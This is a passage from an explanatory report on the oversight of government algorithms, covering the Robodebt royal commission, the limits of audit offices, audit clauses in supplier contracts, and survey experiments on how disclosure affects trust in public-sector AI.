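The commission found that lawyers at the social services department had advised against the plan in late 2014, before the program began. They thought the department could not lawfully base debts on averaged income without a change in the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 left out this advice. Officials later misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the program in 2017. An outside law firm concluded in 2018 that the averaging was unlawful, but the department left the firm's advice in draft. The consultancy PwC received almost a million dollars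 for a review of the program but never delivered the final report.

Even an excellent register and generous access to documents would not have revealed some of these facts. A register entry would have described the averaging but not the lawyers' objection to it. A request for PwC's final report would have failed because there wasn't one. Sworn testimony and the witnesses' emails were needed to explain why a damaging document had stayed a draft.

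The ombudsman had legal powers of his own, but his 2017 report still helped the government defend the program. All the bodies in this section face the same risk, because an inspector who relies on an agency's account can make that account seem more credible.

All this came out about eight years after the first legal advice and more than three years after the averaging stopped. The commission could assign responsibility and recommend reforms, but it was too late to prevent any of the false debts. Royal commissions are also rare and expensive, and a government decides whether to set one up. This one came only after the government that had run Robodebt lost an election.

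### Skills, secrecy and narrow remits

Inspectors need staff who understand models, and such people are hard to find. In the NAO's survey, 70% of government bodies named a lack of skills as an obstacle to adopting AI. Audit offices and regulators have to recruit from the same small pool, usually at public-sector pay. An audit office without such staff can still examine contracts and access lists and check for missing assessments, which may be one reason audits so often find faults in these areas.

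Auditors may also learn things they cannot publish. In Australia, the government's chief legal officer can order the Auditor-General to leave information out of a report if publishing it would harm the public interest. The chief legal officer used this power in 2018 to remove parts of an audit of army vehicles made by the defence company Thales. A supplier of a fraud score could ask for similar treatment, and if the request were granted, readers would know only that the auditors had found something.

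An AI system can go uninspected if no inspector's remit covers it. After Rotterdam's city auditors warned about the model that scored welfare recipients, a member of the national parliament asked about algorithms in local government. The minister declined to order a national investigation, partly because municipalities are responsible for such inquiries themselves, according to Compact, a Dutch journal on IT. Rotterdam had capable auditors of its own, but the same kind of model might have gone uninspected in a small town.

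### Models that belong to the supplier

In its slides, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) listed data and algorithms owned by outside suppliers among the threats it saw. Three years later, government organisations had bought 83 of the 287 AI systems they were using or trying out. One organisation told the court that IT products increasingly contain AI, so an organisation could easily acquire AI without knowing it.

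An audit office's right to see everything an agency has is of little use if the agency lacks the information the auditors need. The Dutch identity office could not show the auditors that its passport photo software worked, because it could not verify this itself. The problem is worse with a commercial language model, because the department sends text to a company's computers and gets text back, and neither the department nor its auditor can inspect the model.

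Public bodies can settle inspectors' access in their contracts with suppliers. The Netherlands Court of Audit recommended that ministers put their agreements with suppliers in writing and monitor compliance continuously. The city of Amsterdam has standard terms for buying algorithmic systems that oblige the supplier to cooperate with audits. The terms separate information the city may publish, such as the main design choices, from technical details that only an auditor may see, in confidence. Model clauses for public buyers across the EU build on Amsterdam's terms but are voluntary.

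In Britain, the minister told parliament in November 2025 that suppliers have to give departments enough information for a transparency record, with exemptions for commercially sensitive material, according to Parallel Parliament. This requirement doesn't include a right to test the AI systems.

A useful audit clause would depend on the product. For a fraud score built to order, an agency can reasonably demand the code, the training data and the trained model. The developer of a general language model is unlikely to open it for one department. The department could still ask for:

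- a fixed version of the model, and notice before the company changes it;
- logs of what staff entered and what the model answered;
- permission to run its own tests and publish the results;
- the same rights for the national audit office and the relevant regulators.

Such terms would have helped the Dutch identity office even if it never saw the code. The office could have run several thousand acceptable photographs of people with different skin colours through the software and compared how often the software rejected each group's photographs. If the version had been fixed, the office would also have known that it was testing the same software its counters used.

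Small public buyers may lack the bargaining power to insist on audit clauses. Britain has about 1,500 public contracts for AI, worth a reported 3.35 billion pounds, according to the Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026). The digital rights group and MPs from three parties want the government to regulate these systems. One of the MPs, Victoria Collins, argues that members of the public should not have to identify and challenge harmful systems themselves. If every public buyer had to include the same audit clause, suppliers could not avoid it by favouring less demanding buyers.

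## Experiments and surveys on disclosure and perceived legitimacy

Finding in a survey that people who have used a government's AI register trust the government more than people who have not would not show that the register increased their trust, because people who already trust the government may be more likely to visit its websites. Researchers therefore study how disclosure affects perceived legitimacy by running experiments that randomly assign which information people receive.

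### Survey experiments and conjoint experiments

In a survey experiment, participants read a vignette, a short description of a situation, and a computer randomly chooses which version each person sees. Suppose 1,000 people read about a benefits claim that was refused because of a score, and 500 of them also read the reason for the refusal. The two groups will be much alike in age, politics and earlier experience with officials, because only chance divided them. If the 500 who read the reason trust the score clearly more, reading it is the best explanation for the difference.

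A conjoint experiment tests several features at once by having participants choose between two systems whose features vary at random, such as accuracy, whether the public can read the rules, and whether citizens helped design the system. Because of this random variation, systems with public rules are no more accurate on average than the others, so if participants choose them more often, they must care about the rules being public. Participants also have to give something up, whereas in an ordinary survey nearly everyone can favour both accuracy and openness.

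The averages can still favor public rules when most participants prefer secret ones, a problem Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik describe in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022). Suppose 40% of participants always choose the system with public rules, however accurate it is. The other 60% choose the more accurate system and, if the two are equally accurate, prefer secret rules because they worry about fraud. If public and secret rules are equally common, and so are high and low accuracy, participants will choose 52.5% of the systems with public rules and 47.5% of those with secret rules.

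Choices in such surveys can come close to real behaviour. In 2015, Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared survey answers with real votes in Swiss towns, where residents had voted on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. The characteristics that mattered in the real votes had similar effects in the survey. But the Swiss voters had received a short description of each applicant, much like the ones in the survey, whereas someone who loses a benefit seldom gets a clear list of the system's features.

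### Access for experts and explanations for applicants

A government can let independent experts examine an algorithm's code and data, or it can explain a decision in terms the affected person understands. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) calls the first accessibility and the second explainability, and tested their effects separately in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*.

According to Valderrama and colleagues, the 897 participants were a representative sample of the Dutch population. In one scenario, an applicant was refused a visa for having visited a "suspect country". The other was about deciding when to search a home for possible welfare fraud. Officials have little discretion in the visa case and a lot in the welfare case.

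| | Visa refusal | Suspected welfare fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the decision | More trust in the algorithm | More trust in the algorithm |
| Access for independent experts | No statistically significant effect | More trust in the algorithm |

In the welfare case, an explanation also increased trust in the officials who used the algorithm. Grimmelikhuijsen concludes that access alone is not enough to build citizens' trust.

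Expert access may still affect trust in the visa case, although the experiment detected no effect there. If half of the 897 participants read each version, the margin of error for the difference in trust would be about 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

*A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study. Explanations again increased trust, but expert access also mattered. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The two studies disagree less than that suggests, since access also had an effect in one of the two original scenarios. The evidence is firmer for explanations than for access.

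Of the two measures, explaining individual decisions has the more reliable effect on trust but is less useful for detecting discrimination, because an explanation of one refusal does not show how a system treats whole groups. This is a difficulty for governments that want both kinds of legitimacy.

### Whether the content of an explanation matters

Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give citizens recommendations. In their first experiment, 717 people received an explanation of the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, both, or neither. Any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested the effect of telling participants how to get the result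 they wanted.

Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that citizens may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever kind of explanation it gives. If they are right, an agency could gain trust with an explanation that is of little use to anyone. But they compared different kinds of explanation and did not compare accurate explanations with misleading ones, so it is still unclear how bad an explanation would have to be before people noticed.

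Professionals may react differently. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. This suggests that officers may not obey a computer blindly, but also that a good explanation may not correct an officer's mistaken hunch.

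Other experiments have compared access with accountability, meaning that someone has to answer for the system. In *Is Algorithmic Accessibility Sufficient?*, Li and Sun (2025) ran two survey experiments and found that accountability had the stronger influence. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats*, which reports three experiments with 1,135 participants in China, found that accountability mattered most when the AI's decision left people worse off, while effectiveness mattered more when the decision was in their favour.

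These results fit the view that publishing information achieves little without a forum, since participants seem to want someone who can act on it. They also suggest that an agency could misjudge public opinion by asking only its satisfied clients, because people whose benefits arrive on time have little reason to wonder who would answer for an error.

### What people give up for effectiveness

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that people interviewed in Finland about AI in public services mentioned transparency and explainability most often as conditions for trust. The interviewees did not have to say what they would give up for either.

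König, Felfeli and colleagues (2024, first published online in 2022) ran two conjoint experiments with more than 3,000 participants from representative German samples for *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*. Participants chose between algorithms for policing and health care that differed in effectiveness, transparency and whether stakeholders had helped design them. They were willing to trade transparency and stakeholder involvement for more effectiveness.

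Transparency can still matter to citizens. A participant in a conjoint experiment reads how effective each algorithm is and can take the figure as given. Outside the experiment, the agency or its supplier usually provides that figure, and citizens need some transparency to know whether to believe it. A fairer test would present one algorithm whose effectiveness independent auditors have confirmed and another with only the supplier's word for it.

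People may also want openness for different reasons. A claimant may value an explanation because it helps her find an error, or because she thinks the state owes her one even when its decision is correct. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses a conjoint experiment to study this question in recruitment. The answer matters for government too, because a perfectly accurate system that gave no explanations might satisfy a claimant who only wants errors corrected, but would not satisfy one who thinks she is owed an explanation.

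### An algorithm that divides the EU budget

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich's *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) varied who makes a decision rather than what the public learns about it, but it is still a useful baseline because it measured input, throughput and output legitimacy separately.

In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read about 250 words on how the EU divides its annual budget. Depending on the version, politicians made the decision, an algorithm made it alone, or politicians chose among the algorithm's suggestions. All participants saw the same chart of the resulting budget. They rated input legitimacy by whether people like them could influence the process, and throughput legitimacy by whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. They rated output legitimacy by whether the decision would reach its goals and whether they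 agreed with it.

The table shows how far the ratings of the other two arrangements differed from those for politicians alone, on five-point scales.

| Measure | Algorithm alone | Politicians with algorithm's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput legitimacy | −0.35 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Output: reaching the goals | −0.22 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Output: agreement with the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 (not significant) |

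Letting the algorithm decide alone has modest effects. The largest, on input legitimacy, corresponds to a correlation of 0.25, so the arrangement explains about 6% of the variation in people's answers. Politicians also scored low on this measure, averaging 1.90 out of 5. Participants therefore rated the algorithm below an arrangement in which they already felt they had little say.

The result for goals is the most instructive because participants thought the budget less likely to improve transport or protect the environment if an algorithm had drawn it up, even though it was identical in all three versions. Perceived output legitimacy evidently depends on more than the output. An agency could get a poor rating for an excellent system, or improve its rating for a poor one by attributing the same result to a politician.

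The participants were not typical of Germany, because 59% had a university-level education. Attitudes may also have changed since chatbots became common. The scenario was unrealistic too, as no government was planning to let an algorithm set the EU budget. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) made a more realistic comparison, between human decisions on energy policy with and without AI support.

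### Praise and warnings in three British services

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three vignettes, about tax administration, welfare benefits and the risk assessments used in bail decisions. For each service, participants read one of three versions, chosen at random: humans did the work, AI did routine parts of it with clear benefits, or AI did so with the same benefits but the text added a warning. The three possible warnings were that government would come to depend on AI and lose its own expertise, that people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could properly see how it reached them.

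The description of AI with benefits increased average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also strengthened the feeling of losing control by 0.36 points. The share of participants who wanted the state to use more AI fell from 45% to 23%, perhaps because the state in the vignette was already using some.

All three warnings lowered trust below the level for human officials, even though participants had just read about the benefits. On a scale from 1 to 7, the feeling of losing control rose from 4.14 with human officials to between 5.36 and 5.43. Between 66% and 71% of those who read a warning wanted less AI.

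Wuttke and colleagues fear "failure by success", in which early gains make AI popular until people learn about its drawbacks. This is reasonable, but one survey cannot test how opinion develops over years. The vignettes also warned people about a problem without describing an agency's attempts to deal with it.

Participants who read a warning learned that the system had a serious defect, while those who read only about benefits could assume that it had none, so this experiment is not evidence that transparency lowers trust. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to give everyone the same defective system and vary whether the agency admits the defect, a journalist reveals it, or nobody mentions it. Trust might fall less when the agency admits the defect than when a journalist reveals it.

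An earlier American experiment has the same limit. Schiff, Schiff and Pierson questioned 1,460 adults in June 2019 about risk scores in child welfare and the courts, as Valderrama and colleagues report. Reading about a biased score lowered people's opinion of the government the most. Reading about an opaque one also lowered trust and support, though it did not significantly change how participants expected the score to affect them personally. Conservatives reacted less negatively than liberals, so the same disclosure could have quite different effects in a conservative city and a liberal one.

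### People who depend on the decisions

Most of these experiments sample the general public, few of whom will ever be subject to the system being studied. If one person in twenty receives a benefit, a representative sample of 900 contains about 45 recipients, which is too few for precise results about them.

The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which welfare recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions less than other people did. Non-recipients overestimated the recipients' trust, even when the researchers offered a reward for a realistic guess. A hypothetical right of appeal increased trust only slightly and did not change the recipients' basic rejection of AI in these decisions.

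An official who has never claimed a benefit may therefore be a poor judge of how claimants will react to a new system. The small effect of the right of appeal is also a reason not to treat such rights as a way to win acceptance. They are worth having because they correct errors, and claimants may have good reason to wait until they have seen them work before accepting the system.

Several of the studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* found that trust in an AI system also depends on trust in the institution that uses it. Parents whom the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused of fraud are unlikely to read its explanations the same way as study participants who have never dealt with it.

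### The British evaluation

The British government designed its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard partly to increase trust, and the Government Digital Service calls open communication about where, how and why public bodies use algorithmic tools "key to maintaining public trust". The research behind the standard gave little reason to expect a large effect on trust. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* drew on an online community and focus groups with 36 people, who discussed algorithms for allocating police officers, recruiting staff and reading number plates in car parks.

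At first the participants knew almost nothing about the public sector's use of such algorithms. They wanted all the information to be available somewhere, but expected experts such as journalists and researchers to read it for them. BritainThinks concluded that publication might increase public understanding and trust, but only slightly, because few people care much about the subject. A study of 36 people cannot establish the size of an effect, but this forecast is plausible.

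In May 2025 the Government Digital Service planned to assess whether the records were achieving their original aims. Its roadmap now lists an evaluation of their effect on public trust as completed in March 2026. The agency says the team analysed published records to determine how well they increase understanding and trust, and gained insights for future reporting. Only this announcement is public, and it includes no results, sample or description of the method. The agency's advisory panel on responsible AI discussed the standard that June, but the published summary of the meeting, Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary* (2026), also contains no findings from the evaluation.

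The announcement mentions an analysis of records but no survey or experiment. Officials can read records to check whether the text is clear and the fields are complete, but not to learn whether the records make anyone trust the government more. To learn that, they would have to show records to some people and not to others. A government that asks departments to be open about their tools should also publish how it evaluated that openness, especially if the records turned out to have no effect.

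### When disclosure should lower trust

Suppose a government uses two fraud scores. One wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants and the other 20%. Researchers divide people into three groups. The first learns only that the scores exist, the second also reads that the agency takes fairness very seriously, and the third reads the error rates. The share of people who accept each score might look like this:

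| Information | Accept the accurate score | Accept the faulty score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reassuring statement | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Error rates | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Only people who read the error rates can tell the good system from the bad one, yet the reassuring statement raises average acceptance and the error rates don't change it. A disclosure can therefore be very useful even when a trust experiment finds no average effect, and a negative result may only mean that the researchers chose a bad system as their example. The better measure is the difference in acceptance between good and bad systems, which is zero for the reassuring statement and 40 points for the error rates.

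Disclosure can also lower trust without good reason. In an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues (2020), which Valderrama and colleagues review, 200 people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of a model's predictions. Some also saw how confident the model was, or which words had influenced it. This information made them trust the model less, mainly when it was right, and they made more mistakes. Judging film reviews is very different from making welfare decisions, but the study shows why researchers should measure the quality of people's judgements as well as their trust.

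Disclosure may make people more careful as well as less trusting. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no notice about the use of AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Only the detailed notice lowered trust. Both notices led readers to check sources more often, and the detailed one had the stronger effect. The experiment was small and not about government, but a similar reaction among benefits claimants would be welcome, because someone who trusts a decision a little less and therefore checks the income figure in it is better protected than someone who doesn't check.

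### Why acceptance is weak evidence of legitimacy

Participants in these experiments usually read a few sentences about a system that does not affect them. In the British study by Wuttke and colleagues, the median participant finished all three vignettes and the questions in six and a half minutes, and participants had to stay on each vignette for at least 30 seconds. Citizens face no such requirement with a register entry. If an entry raised trust by half a point among its readers, but only 2% of people read it, average trust would rise by 0.01 points.

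Participants also answer right after reading. The question of whether the government acts in its citizens' interests is meant to measure a settled attitude, but a single page about efficient tax administration moved the answers by half a point. The full effect is unlikely to last until the next day, let alone survive a wrongful demand for repayment.

The studies also measure different things under similar names. Trust in an algorithm, trust in the official who uses it, trust in government, agreement with a decision and a wish for more AI can change in different directions. In the British experiment, trust in government and the feeling of losing control rose together, so whether the AI with benefits gained or lost perceived legitimacy depends on which of the two a reader considers more important.

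A larger difficulty is that people can accept a system because of misleading information. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check still describes the abandoned welfare model as fairer than current practice and leaves out the disappointing pilot. Researchers could show half of their participants the published entry and the other half the same entry with the pilot's results added. Participants who saw the published entry would probably be more accepting of the system, and the difference would be due to the omission. Das and colleagues expect such selective disclosure to keep public trust apparently stable while eroding it over time. A survey could easily test the first half of that prediction, but testing the second would take years.

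Participants' rejection of a system also does not prove that it is illegitimate. They may dislike an accurate and lawful program because they associate AI with films or scandals, and most vignettes omit the information needed to judge a program's legal basis or errors.

### What a field experiment would need

The most convincing test would involve real decisions. A benefits agency could send the legally required notice to everyone whose claim it refuses, and randomly vary what else it includes. One group would receive only the notice, a second would also receive a plain explanation of their own result, and a third would receive that explanation together with the system's error rates and an auditor's findings. No one would lose information they were entitled to. If people in the same town were likely to compare letters, the agency could randomise by local office instead, though it would then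 need many offices.

Researchers should ask about trust some weeks later and again after any appeal. They should also test whether people understood the decision, for example by asking which income figure the agency had used. Appeals would be a better outcome to measure than satisfaction, but counting them would not be enough, because more appeals could mean either that wrongly refused people had noticed the mistake or that the letter had confused people whom the agency had refused correctly.

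To separate the two, independent reviewers would have to decide which refusals were wrong, without knowing which letter each person received. Suppose 10% of wrongly refused people appeal after the ordinary letter and 20% after the fuller one. Researchers would need about 200 wrongly refused people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If 5% of refusals are wrong, the reviewers would have to examine about 4,000 files per group to find that many.

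That is a lot of work, but the agency would also learn how often its system is wrong and could correct the refusals that the reviewers found mistaken. It should agree in advance to let the researchers publish whatever they find. Otherwise it could block publication if the fuller letter lowered trust, even if the letter had helped twice as many wrongly refused people to appeal.
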